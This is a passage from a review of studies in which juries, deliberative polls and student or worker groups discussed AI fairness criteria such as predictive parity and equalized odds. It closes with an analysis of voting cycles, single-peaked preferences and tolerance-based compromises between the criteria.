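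Some experts objected to the trade-off, arguing that the decisions of accurate systems can often be explained too, though with more difficulty. The ICO accepts that the choice was artificial and that the materials arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out how reliably the systems would perform when conditions changed. It says this may have led jurors to trust the accuracy figures too much. But it also says that it needed a simple choice between clearly different systems, and that it wanted to know what people think of accurate but opaque systems because it expected them to become more common.

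This defence works for research but would be less convincing if a regulator used the votes to justify buying opaque systems. The organisers of a jury on fairness criteria, by contrast, would not be inventing the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds.

The ICO's other concern was that the question's wording may have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who receive a correct decision. At later meetings with people who develop and use AI, some attendees asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

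They might not have, but that wording would be slanted too. A patient who already knows that the diagnosis is wrong gains nothing from the system's 95% accuracy and has good reason to want an explanation. Before the diagnosis, nobody knows who will be in that position, and a more accurate system puts fewer people in it. Jurors probably need to consider both points of view. Questions about fairness criteria can also be slanted, either towards a harmless person who is flagged or towards a judge who has to rely on the flag.

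### A jury that started from the machine

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, examine how a jury's format affects what its members can discuss. They helped design a jury in Brussels on a question more obviously about distribution than the choice between accuracy and explanations. About 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households receive electricity during a brownout. The residents ranked households and values, and set conditions for putting those values into practice.

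The researchers analysed 24 hours of transcripts, observers' notes, and surveys from before and after the jury. Their article focuses on the method rather than on which households or values the jurors ranked highest. They treat a jury as a designed object that makes some actions easy and others difficult. Brainstorming, for example, often has a rule against criticising ideas, which helps shy people contribute but makes it harder to say that an idea is unfair.

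Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude that the jury gave residents a real hearing and helped them make sense of the problem, but that the format narrowed the problem and discouraged other ways of thinking about it. The scenario assumed that one response to an uncertain electricity supply would be to let software allocate it, and the organisers asked jurors what principles and limits should govern such a system. They did not ask whether the city should prevent brownouts or whether neighbours should arrange to share electricity. Pop Stefanija and Heyman also found that the jury's recommendations risked being as general as the expert-written AI principles they were supposed to improve on.

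Their remedy is for organisers to examine how their own method and institution frame the discussion. This is sound, but every jury needs some limits, because a group that can redefine its question may never answer it. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the question but let jurors record that they reject it. Jurors considering a court's risk tool could choose between predictive parity and equalized odds, and separately say whether the court should use the tool at all. Otherwise a juror who opposes the tool would have to pick a criterion anyway, and officials could count that vote as support for the tool.

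Like the ICO, Pop Stefanija and Heyman reported these problems in a jury they had helped to create, which makes both accounts more credible. But neither the British juries nor the Brussels one tested how much the framing mattered. Such a test would require randomly assigning people to groups with different framings.

### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on SB 24-205, a 2024 Colorado law meant to prevent discrimination by AI. The law required companies that build or use AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to take care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants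 discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies.

The lab's summary omits which opinions moved and how far, but the group sizes indicate roughly what the poll could detect. If opinion on a proposal were evenly split, chance could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the 52 Colorado participants and their 67 controls, and about nine points between the two national groups. Measuring the same people before and after can reduce this margin, but only if their answers are fairly stable. The Colorado sample could therefore miss all but large effects. It is useful mainly as a repeat of the national poll, although Coloradans had a reason to care more about the outcome.

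None of the topics the lab lists is a choice between fairness criteria, though the law could have supplied one. An amendment by the bill's sponsor (Rodriguez, 2024, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003*) defined algorithmic discrimination as a raised risk of unlawful "differential treatment or impact". Avoiding one of these kinds of discrimination can cause the other. For example, a lender that applies one cut-off to everyone treats applicants alike but may approve far fewer people from one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues described the same conflict in bail decisions. Participants could support a ban on algorithmic discrimination without considering which kind they would tolerate to avoid the other.

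### What became of the law

The law that participants discussed never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged it in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the court suspended enforcement because a replacement seemed likely. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the changes in its advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Companies no longer have to assess a system's likely effects before using it, but they must tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask to correct wrong data and have a human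 review the decision.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its details were still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. The state published draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for a hearing on 26 October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 more months before companies have to comply. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has suggested in a proposed policy statement that federal law may override the act. It objects that the act pressures developers to alter what their systems produce.

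The governor convened a working group of consumer organisations, hospitals, school districts and companies, which produced the compromise behind the new law. The group started work in the same month as the poll and approved its framework unanimously, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. The framework concentrated on notices, corrections and human review. Groups with opposed interests can often agree on such procedures, because a right to human review does not commit anyone to a view of which error rates should be equal. Any company that tests its system for bias still faces that question, because somebody has to decide what the test measures.

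### Support for AI after learning about it

A Norwegian deliberative poll covered the use of AI in three areas: parole decisions, which are close to the subject of the COMPAS dispute, decisions about where to resettle refugees, and a programme to move people from welfare into work. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues compared participants with a control group in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. According to the abstract published by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, participants became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning more about them.

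The researchers present this as experimental evidence for a link between knowledge and support. Earlier studies had found the link only by comparing people who already knew more with people who knew less. The control group makes it more likely that the event caused the change, but it cannot show that knowledge was the cause, because participants also met experts, talked to one another and spent hours thinking about the subject.

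Stanford's centre reports that people also saw AI more positively after the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots, and the British jurors described a similar change of attitude. Familiarity may well reduce fears of AI, especially fears that come from films. But it may not increase support for fairness criteria, since Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a criterion better tended to like it slightly less. And someone who becomes more positive about using AI in parole decisions still has to decide whether equal error rates matter more than equally reliable predictions.

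In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The partners included Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies with an interest in selling such systems. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms rather than assume them.

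The announcement describes participants' final views but gives no figures for how far they had moved. For risky tasks, participants accepted the technology on the condition that it came with a safeguard. A panel on a court's risk tool might likewise approve the tool as long as a judge reviews every flag. That could be a wise condition, but the flags' error rates would still differ between groups, and the panel would not yet have said which differences it accepts.

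## Studies in which people discussed the fairness criteria themselves

A few research teams have asked groups to discuss fairness criteria, or the error rates that the criteria compare. The discussions took place in classrooms, research sessions and workplace meetings rather than in citizens' juries or deliberative polls. Some teams recorded what the group decided and others recorded what its members thought in private, and one can't be inferred from the other.

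### Agreeing and being persuaded

A group agrees when its members accept a common decision, even if none of them has been persuaded to change their own view of which criterion is best. For example, three people who prefer equalized odds and three who prefer predictive parity might all accept a rule that comes fairly close to both, while still thinking their own criterion is better. Discussion can also persuade people without producing agreement. Two members of another group might change sides after hearing a good argument, while a third refuses to accept any common rule.

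A court needs one rule for its risk tool, so it may be enough for people to agree on a rule even if nobody changed their mind. To show that discussion persuaded people, a study needs their private answers from before and after it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer collected these in their experiments on income distribution, but most studies of fairness criteria have not.

### A class before and after a lecture

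Pierson appears to have run the first quantitative test of whether views on algorithmic fairness can change. The participants were 87 students, 65 men and 22 women, in two undergraduate computer science classes on ethical and social issues. They read ProPublica's article on COMPAS before class, then completed a survey. Pierson then gave an hour-long lecture with time for questions and discussion, and the students answered the same questions again. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a stronger yes.

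| Question | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a program that recommends courses use gender, if that makes it more accurate but steers women away from science? | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Should a court's program avoid racial disparities at the expense of accuracy? | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Should courts use programs rather than judges to predict reoffending? | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
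| May companies keep the details of criminal justice algorithms secret? | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Is COMPAS unfair? | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Students became about one point more supportive of using programs instead of judges, and about half a point more opposed to secrecy. They also became slightly more willing to let the course program use gender, which surprised Pierson. All three changes were statistically significant. Students became a little less sure that COMPAS was unfair, but that change was not significant.

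None of the questions named a fairness criterion. The question on racial disparities came closest. It described a program that rates black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, even among defendants who will not reoffend. Students had to weigh removing that disparity, which is roughly what predictive equality requires, against losing accuracy, and their average answer hardly changed.

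When Pierson asked students whether any of their views had changed, 74% said at least one had changed slightly, 17% significantly and 1% totally. The other 8% said their opinions were exactly the same. Some of the 92% who reported a change may have said so out of politeness, since they were telling a lecturer whether the lecture had affected them.

After discussion, the students' answers about the course program were more spread out, and those about COMPAS slightly more so, because an opinion that most students had shared at the start lost some of its support. The differences between men and women did not consistently shrink. The wider spread does not necessarily mean that the discussion went badly, because people who discover that a question is hard have good reason to give up an easy consensus. One student wrote that algorithmic fairness "is much harder than I anticipated".

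### Whether facts move people more than values

Pierson suggests that views on objective matters, such as whether programs predict better than judges, may be easier to change than views on which definition of fairness is best. The largest change fits this, since students were swayed by the argument that judges have the same problems as algorithms and also make worse, less consistent predictions. By contrast, most students still thought COMPAS was unfair, even though much of the lecture covered weaknesses in ProPublica's analysis and several students said its article had been one-sided.

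The other answers fit less well, because students also changed their views on whether a program may use gender and whether companies may keep secrets, which are largely questions of value. Facts may have contributed to the change on gender, because students learned that leaving it out does not stop a program from inferring it from other information. On secrecy, Pierson presented openness as a principle that almost all academics accept, so students may have been deferring to experts.

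How balanced the lecture was on each topic could explain the pattern just as well as the difference between facts and values. On secrecy and judges, the arguments favored one side. On COMPAS, students learned that the tool failed one reasonable definition of fairness and met another, which is a reason to feel less certain but not to declare it fair. The average change on COMPAS was small, but it differed between women and men. Women's average fell by 0.6 points, as much as on secrecy, while men's fell by 0.1, though with only 22 women this difference may be chance. Five questions and one lecture are too few to show that discussion changes views about values less than beliefs about facts, and in the deliberative poll on electoral reform, a goal based on values gained more support than a factual belief did.

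Pierson had no control group and did not separate the effect of the discussion from that of the lecture. The students had also read ProPublica's side of the dispute before they first gave their opinion of COMPAS, so they were not new to the subject. The study is evidence that individual opinions on algorithmic fairness can shift within an hour. It did not test whether discussion leads to agreement, because nobody asked the class to decide anything together.

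### Fourteen student teams and eight models

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Value Cards*, did ask for a joint decision. They gave 56 students at Carnegie Mellon University short descriptions of eight models built from ProPublica's data to predict reoffending. Each description showed the model's accuracy, its false positive and false negative rates, and how far these differed between black and white defendants. No model was best on every measure. One was right about 70% of the time. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 15% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 6% of the white ones. It missed 57% of black reoffenders and 77% of white ones.

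Each student first chose a model alone. Teams of about four then discussed the models on Zoom and wrote a joint recommendation. Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model. One of them gave special weight to the false positive rate because it started from the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. The members of another team all wanted accuracy and small differences between groups, but they failed to agree because they saw no objective basis for ranking one kind of error above the other. Laughlin's work would lead us to expect this when nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

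The researchers did not ask students to choose a model individually again after the discussion, so it is unknown how many of those who signed a joint recommendation had come to prefer it. They did repeat a more general question about which measures matter most when tuning an algorithm. Students named an average of 2.3 measures before the discussion and 2.8 after it, a statistically significant increase. Many had initially favored the most accurate model, and some later wrote that accuracy alone does not account for the harm errors do to society.

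Shen and colleagues treat the longer lists as a sign that students had recognised more of the values at stake. This interpretation is reasonable, but naming more measures is also a way to avoid choosing between them. After hearing everyone's arguments, one student concluded that every aspect was equally important. Jurors who reached the same conclusion would understand the problem better but would still not have chosen a criterion.

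Eight of the teams also received role cards. One member spoke as a judge who wanted accuracy, one as a defendant who feared false positives, one as a resident who feared false negatives, and one as an advocate for equal treatment of the two racial groups. The roles helped some students imagine how an error affects people, but several said the card had made them more stubborn, and one admitted to fighting for the role instead of considering the others. The cards had no significant effect on how many measures students later named. Organisers who invite jurors to speak for a particular group could make them more stubborn too.

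Students' average score on a test of the measures rose from 68% before the activity to 84% a week later. But the students were also learning about machine learning in the course at the time, and every team took part in a discussion, so there was no comparison group to show whether discussion alone caused the rise.

### Three teams asked to agree on a criterion

*EARN Fairness* is the study closest to a citizens' jury on choosing among fairness criteria. Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47, with no background in AI, for two one-hour sessions. In the first session, each person worked with a researcher and used software that explained a credit-rating model and eight fairness criteria. Participants then ranked their three favourite criteria in private, gave their reasons and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

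Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first. They wanted the system to compare applicants who were alike in relevant ways, such as employment or savings. Six ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first, counting two people who could not separate these criteria. Equal opportunity and equalized odds had one supporter each. Nobody ranked demographic parity or predictive parity first.

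The researchers then formed three teams of six, placing people with similar rankings in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the second session, which left the last team with five. The researchers told the teams that every member had to approve the result, but let them choose how to reach it.

The first team mostly voted. Its members dropped the three least popular criteria and narrowed the rest to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, which had three supporters each. They argued about the merits only after that. One member objected that a group criterion could give credit to only one of two applicants with the same income, just because they belonged to different groups. Another replied that comparing groups was needed to keep society as a whole equal. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and apply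 counterfactual fairness if somebody complained.

In the second team, each member presented their three favourite criteria and explained their reasons, but nobody changed their mind. A vote didn't settle the choice either, because the members would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested using conditional statistical parity and then a criterion for individuals. Most wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual criterion, one also wanted consistency, and the team included both.

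Two members dominated the third team's debate. One argued for removing the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status before considering anything else, which favoured counterfactual fairness. The other preferred to compare people with similar jobs and finances. The first argument prevailed, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams therefore reached agreement by combining criteria. Nobody had to show before the vote that a lender could apply the combinations. Members had also privately set very different limits on the gaps they would tolerate between subgroups, such as young women and older men. These limits ranged from 0% to 30% in the second team, and the researchers report no agreed limit. As in the experiments on income distribution, people could accept the same rule while expecting different results from it.

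### How much the private rankings already explain

Luo and colleagues suggest that groups unable to agree give three points to each member's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Applying this scoring to team members' private rankings shows what each team would have chosen without discussion.

| Team | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency | What the team decided |
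|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 points | 8 | 7 | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 7 | Conditional statistical parity, then both of the others |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

The first two teams' decisions matched what the points alone would have produced, except that the second team included both of the criteria that tied for second place. Both decisions can therefore be explained without assuming that anyone was persuaded. Members of the second team may still have learned a good deal from one another, and changes of mind in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

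The third team's decision needs another explanation, because the team put counterfactual fairness first even though it came third on points. Three of the five members backed it early in the debate. One of the three had left it out of their private top three, ranking consistency first and conditional statistical parity second. The argument for removing bias first may have convinced this member. They may also have seen counterfactual fairness as the nearest substitute for consistency, since both criteria concern individuals, or they may have followed a forceful speaker.

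Discussion may also have reduced support for consistency, which scored more points than counterfactual fairness across all 18 people, but which only one team kept in its decision. In the first team, a member pointed out that consistency would be hard to explain because somebody has to define which applicants count as similar. Five people had raised that problem in their private sessions, and this member had not fully appreciated it until the team talked. This is a small but fairly clear case of group reasoning improving someone's understanding.

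### Why a second private ranking matters

Luo and colleagues recorded the teams' discussions and decisions but do not report asking members to rank the criteria again in private. Without private rankings, we cannot infer from the unanimous approval at the end what any member believed.

The person who proposed the second team's compromise had criticised conditional statistical parity in the private session and left it out of their top three. They said that age affects people's employment and credit history, so comparing only people with the same employment or history could hide unfairness between age groups. In the team session, they suggested using this criterion first and said they liked the idea. They may have come to see its advantages, or they may still have disliked it and wanted to end a deadlock. Another member of the same team had doubted in private that counterfactual fairness made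 much practical difference, but supported it in the final package.

A second private ranking, which would have taken a few minutes, could have shown whether members had changed their views or agreed to a compromise without changing them. If their rankings had moved towards the decision, the discussion had probably influenced them.

The teams' seventeen members had no training in AI, but they understood the criteria well enough to argue about them and reached three decisions without help. For 13 of them, the combined rule included their own first choice, and only one person got nothing from their private top three. *EARN Fairness* succeeded as an attempt to find a rule that people could live with, but the missing ranking makes it an incomplete test of whether discussion changes convictions.

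### Criteria that people write on their own

People also combine criteria when they have nobody to bargain with, so the teams' combined rules were not necessarily compromises made to reach agreement. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to write their own criteria for a credit-rating model. Each person worked alone with a researcher for about 95 minutes, although the researchers had tried out a group workshop while preparing the study.

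The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen were existing criteria used unchanged, eight combined existing criteria, and six were new rules about the system's results. The other 18 were rules about how the system should use information, whatever its results. For example, one person wanted credit history to count most, and gender and age not to count at all.

Six people wrote the eight combined criteria, each of which required all its parts to hold at once. One person wanted men and women to receive good ratings at the same rate and each individual's rating to stay the same if their gender changed. This mixture of group and individual fairness resembles what all three *EARN Fairness* teams agreed on. The teams' decisions may therefore reflect what some members wanted from the start as well as what they were willing to concede. Only asking members privately after the negotiation could have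 shown how much the decisions reflected each.

The study also suggests that a fixed list of criteria leaves out much of what people care about. Nine of the 18 participants wanted the system to exclude certain facts, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. The *EARN Fairness* list has no criterion for excluding information. A jury choosing from that list could agree unanimously on a criterion even if many members thought the system should never have been given these facts.

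Discussion might also change this view. Pierson's students became more willing to let a program use gender after hearing why leaving it out may not work. In Luo and colleagues' study, people wrote their own criteria and heard no opposing arguments from anyone else. Their considered opinions suggest what a panel's members might want to say before the others speak, but they are not evidence of persuasion or agreement.

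### Workplaces and online communities

People who will be affected by a system may discuss it differently from students or paid volunteers. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with nine employees of Kiva, an American non-profit through which people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers receive money. The employees came from five departments and were split into three groups of two to four. Each group met for two one-hour sessions.

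The groups listed everything that might make the recommendations fair, picked the three most important factors and considered how each would affect borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that arrange the loans. The discussions centred on conflicts that no formula in *EARN Fairness* captures. Showing lenders more loans like those they had funded before might keep them lending, which helps borrowers as a whole, but it hides other borrowers. One employee asked how much Kiva should "play God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserve support.

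Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders come back to lend again, and how often loans that are about to expire or are nearly complete get funded. The groups found it much harder to combine their indicators into an overall judgment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee proposed giving each indicator a starting weight and adjusting the weights based on results.

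Agreeing on three things to measure is easier than agreeing on which to sacrifice, because a group can add one person's concern to the list without removing another's. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues expect the indicators to help coworkers understand one another and find a way forward without complete agreement. They did not measure participants' views before and after the workshops, so the study shows partial agreement but not whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Borrowers and lenders did not take part, and employees spoke on their behalf.

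Wikipedia editors have discussed something closer to a choice between error rates. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, held workshops with members of the English and Dutch communities on a system that scores how likely an edit is to be damaging. The editors had to set the score above which the system flags an edit. A lower cut-off catches more damage but flags more good edits, and treating newcomers and experienced editors more equally can make the system less accurate overall. Shen and colleagues report that their tools improved editors' understanding of these trade-offs and helped them decide together. These findings don't show whether editors changed their minds about how strict the cut-off should be.

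In *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023), university staff and students built models of past graduate admissions decisions and used them to discuss how to make admissions fairer. They focused on the university's own decisions rather than on choosing among fairness criteria.

### No known randomized test

Researchers have run many randomized experiments on what people think of algorithmic fairness, but they usually vary what a person reads. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the typical design, in which participants read about an algorithm's decisions and the researchers measure their reactions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two such experiments, on hiring and bail, in which participants did not discuss the question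 with anyone. The experiments varied whether the algorithm prioritized a particular group and whether participants read that the field was systematically unjust.

No known study has randomly assigned some people to discuss fairness criteria and others not to, and recorded everyone's private preferences before and after. The table shows which parts of that design the existing group studies had.

| Study | Private answers before | Joint decision | Private answers after | Comparison with people who did not discuss |
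|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson, 87 students | Yes | Not asked for | Yes | No |
| Shen and colleagues (2020), 14 student teams | Choice of model, and which measures matter | 10 teams agreed | Which measures matter | No |
| Luo and colleagues, *EARN Fairness*, 3 teams | Ranking of criteria | All 3 agreed | None reported | No |
| Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, 3 groups | None reported | Agreed on indicators but not on an overall judgment | None reported | No |

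Modest changes to the *EARN Fairness* procedure would fill the gap. After the private session, researchers could randomly assign people to negotiate in a team, to see five other people's anonymous rankings without their reasons, or to think about the criteria on their own for another hour. Everyone would then rank the criteria again in private. People who only saw the rankings would also learn what others preferred, so comparing them with the teams would show how much the conversation itself changed people's rankings.

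Such a study would not have to be very large. About 20% of the students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's comparison groups changed their first choice without any discussion. If discussion raised that to 40%, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 80 people in each condition. Members of a team influence one another, so the negotiation condition would need more people, perhaps 120 in 20 teams.

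## From individual views to one chosen criterion

A court has to set its risk tool one way even if discussion leaves the panel as divided as it began. A juror can sympathise with both predictive parity and equalized odds, but the tool has to either flag a defendant or not. If the panel fails to choose, the tool keeps its makers' settings, which may favour one criterion. The rule can combine criteria, such as one for age and another for nationality, but somebody has to choose each of them.

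### A vote that goes round in circles

With two options, a majority vote usually produces a winner. With three, it can fail. Suppose 18 jurors fall into three camps of six.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | Predictive parity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
| Camp 2 | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
| Camp 3 | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |

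Predictive parity beats equalized odds by 12 votes to 6, because camps 1 and 3 prefer it. Equalized odds beats demographic parity by the same margin, with votes from camps 1 and 2. But demographic parity also beats predictive parity 12 to 6, with votes from camps 2 and 3. Whichever criterion the panel adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

This is Condorcet's paradox, in which every juror has a consistent ranking but the majority does not. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that no group ranking can then agree with all the two-way votes. The order of voting also determines the result. If jurors first choose between predictive parity and equalized odds, and then put the winner against demographic parity, demographic parity wins. Either of the other two would win if the organiser left it until last.

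With these three rankings, a cycle appears whenever every camp has fewer than half the votes, even if the camps differ in size, as with 8, 5 and 5. A better voting method would not fully solve the problem. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, explain that a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow extends the problem to any procedure that meets a few conditions that seem essential to a fair vote.

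### Options that lie along a line

The cycle disappears if jurors' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each juror likes them less the further they are from that juror's favourite. The three criteria could be lined up by the gap they leave between the shares of each group that the tool flags. In the worked example of groups A and B, this gap is 30 percentage points under predictive parity, 12 under equalized odds and zero under demographic parity.

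Camps 1 and 2 fit this line, but camp 3 does not, because its first and second choices are at opposite ends. Suppose discussion persuades camp 3 that equalized odds is the better second choice because it at least narrows the gap. Equalized odds then beats each of the other two criteria by 12 to 6, although nobody's favourite has changed.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this works. Take the median juror, whose favourite has as many jurors' favourites on one side as on the other. Against any option further to the right, the median juror and everyone to the left prefer the median juror's favourite, and together they are a majority. The same holds in the other direction, so that option beats all the others. (A panel with an even number of members can produce ties.)

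List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings preferences closer to this pattern. They used participants' rankings on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, none of them about AI. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share it fitted.

| Type of issue | Issues | Fitted one line before | Fitted one line after |
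|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed in public, such as electricity policy in Texas | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderately discussed, such as broad goals for electricity supply | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| Widely discussed, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The share rose by an average of 10 points across all 13 issues. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, where the options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the ten issues with a usable knowledge test, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest. Participants mostly still disagreed, though in a more orderly way, since agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues.

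Fairness criteria are little discussed in public, so a panel on them might show a similar rise. Most of the analysis does not compare participants with people who did not deliberate. But the New Haven organisers also surveyed participants halfway through. In each half of the group, rankings moved towards fitting a single line largely while participants were discussing revenue sharing, so discussion is the likely cause there. The practical benefit is less clear, because there was no deadlock to remove. Before deliberation, all 13 issues already had an option that beat or tied with every other option.

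Ottonelli and Porello also question the mechanism. For discussion to work this way, participants must agree on what the choice is mainly about, place the options in the same order, and rank them by distance from their favourite. They argue that this may be even harder than agreeing on an answer, and that it leaves little room for people who see the question in other terms. Members of camp 3, for example, might want a rule that the public can check with one comparison. Demographic parity and predictive parity each need one, and equalized odds needs two. An organiser who steered everyone onto the line about flagged shares would suppress this reasonable concern.

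Discussion could even create incoherent group preferences. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which this tended to happen when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### What real rankings of fairness criteria look like

The private rankings that Luo and colleagues collected for *EARN Fairness* allow a rough check for a shared line, if we assume that people preferred the criteria they listed to those they left out. The three favourites were conditional statistical parity, counterfactual fairness and consistency. The line that fits the most people has conditional statistical parity in the middle and fits 14 of the 18. This is weak evidence of a shared line, because with three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two-thirds of people, or 12 of 18.

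But conditional statistical parity would have beaten all seven other criteria in head-to-head votes, including counterfactual fairness by 11 to 6 and consistency by 12 to 6, so there was no cycle at the top. A panel may therefore have a majority winner without agreeing on what the choice is about. However, predictive parity was nobody's first choice in this study, so a panel considering a court's risk tool could easily divide differently.

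### When the first criterion decides everything

All three *EARN Fairness* teams ranked two or three criteria by priority instead of choosing one. Under a strict ranking, the system must satisfy the first criterion, and the second is used only to choose among the settings that do. The second can therefore affect the result only if more than one setting satisfies the first.

If the risk tool must keep catching 60% of future reoffenders in each group and the panel ranks predictive parity first, then people in A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in B, unless every flag is correct. Jurors who agreed to rank equalized odds second therefore gain nothing from that ranking.

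Equal opportunity leaves more room for a second criterion, which can still determine how many false alarms fall on each group. The order can also assign the criteria to different stages. The first *EARN Fairness* team wanted to use counterfactual fairness only to reconsider a decision after a complaint. The second criterion would then affect some outcomes, though enough successful complaints would change the group rates that the first was meant to control.

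According to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold, but only if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. In the worked example, the true positive rate in B must be two and a half times that in A.

### Which tolerances admit a compromise

Panels can also accept small violations of several criteria. In the worked example, the tool could raise 15 false alarms in A and 12 in B, roughly halfway between the two original settings.

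| | Predictive parity | Compromise | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in A and B | 20 and 8 | 15 and 12 | 10 and 16 |
| False positive rate in A and B | 40% and 10% | 30% and 15% | 20% and 20% |
| Flags that are right in A and B | 60% and 60% | 67% and 50% | 75% and 43% |
| Gap in false positive rate | 30 points | 15 points | 0 |
| Gap in how often a flag is right | 0 | 17 points | 32 points |
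| All errors, including 28 missed reoffenders | 56 | 55 | 54 |

The compromise roughly halves the larger gap on each side and barely changes the number of errors. Whether a panel could adopt it depends on the largest gaps its members will tolerate.

| Largest gap allowed in false positive rate | Largest gap allowed in how often a flag is right | Settings admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | None of the three |
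| 15 points | 15 points | None of the three |
| 20 points | 20 points | Compromise only |
| 30 points | 5 points | Predictive parity only |
| 30 points | 20 points | Predictive parity and compromise |
| 5 points | 35 points | Equalized odds only |

With a tolerance of 15 points, the compromise misses the limit on the reliability of flags by less than two points. Unequal tolerances can in effect restore one side's criterion, so a panel should see which tolerances can be met with its data before it votes on them.

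Many people would reject this compromise at first. In Luo and colleagues' study, participants' limits for gaps between groups averaged about 9 points, and only three of the 18 set a limit high enough to allow a gap of 17. They chose those limits for a different system, without seeing the downsides of a stricter limit.

A stricter limit may require a better tool. One that still caught 60% of reoffenders in each group could meet a 10-point limit on both measures by raising only 13 false alarms, 8 in A and 5 in B, compared with 27 under the compromise. A panel can demand such a tool, but it may not be possible to build one.

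Bell and colleagues show how quickly tolerances open up options in general. Among the combinations of rates that they checked by computer, 3,640 met all three of their conditions exactly, and 199,314 met them within 10 points. It also matters what the panel wants to equalize. If it cares about equal accuracy instead of equally reliable flags, the conflict is much milder. For a base-rate gap d and a tolerance t of up to half of d, they prove that the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the limits is

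4t/d − 4t²/d².

With a base-rate gap of 30 points and a tolerance of 5, this comes to 56%. In the worked example, the equalized-odds setting is right for 70% of people in A and 76% in B, a gap of only 6 points.

Comparing subgroups makes tolerances harder to meet. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest base-rate gap among subgroups such as young women and older men is at least as large as the gap between women and men. Most *EARN Fairness* participants wanted to compare subgroups, and on average they sensibly allowed slightly larger gaps between subgroups (13 points) than between whole groups.

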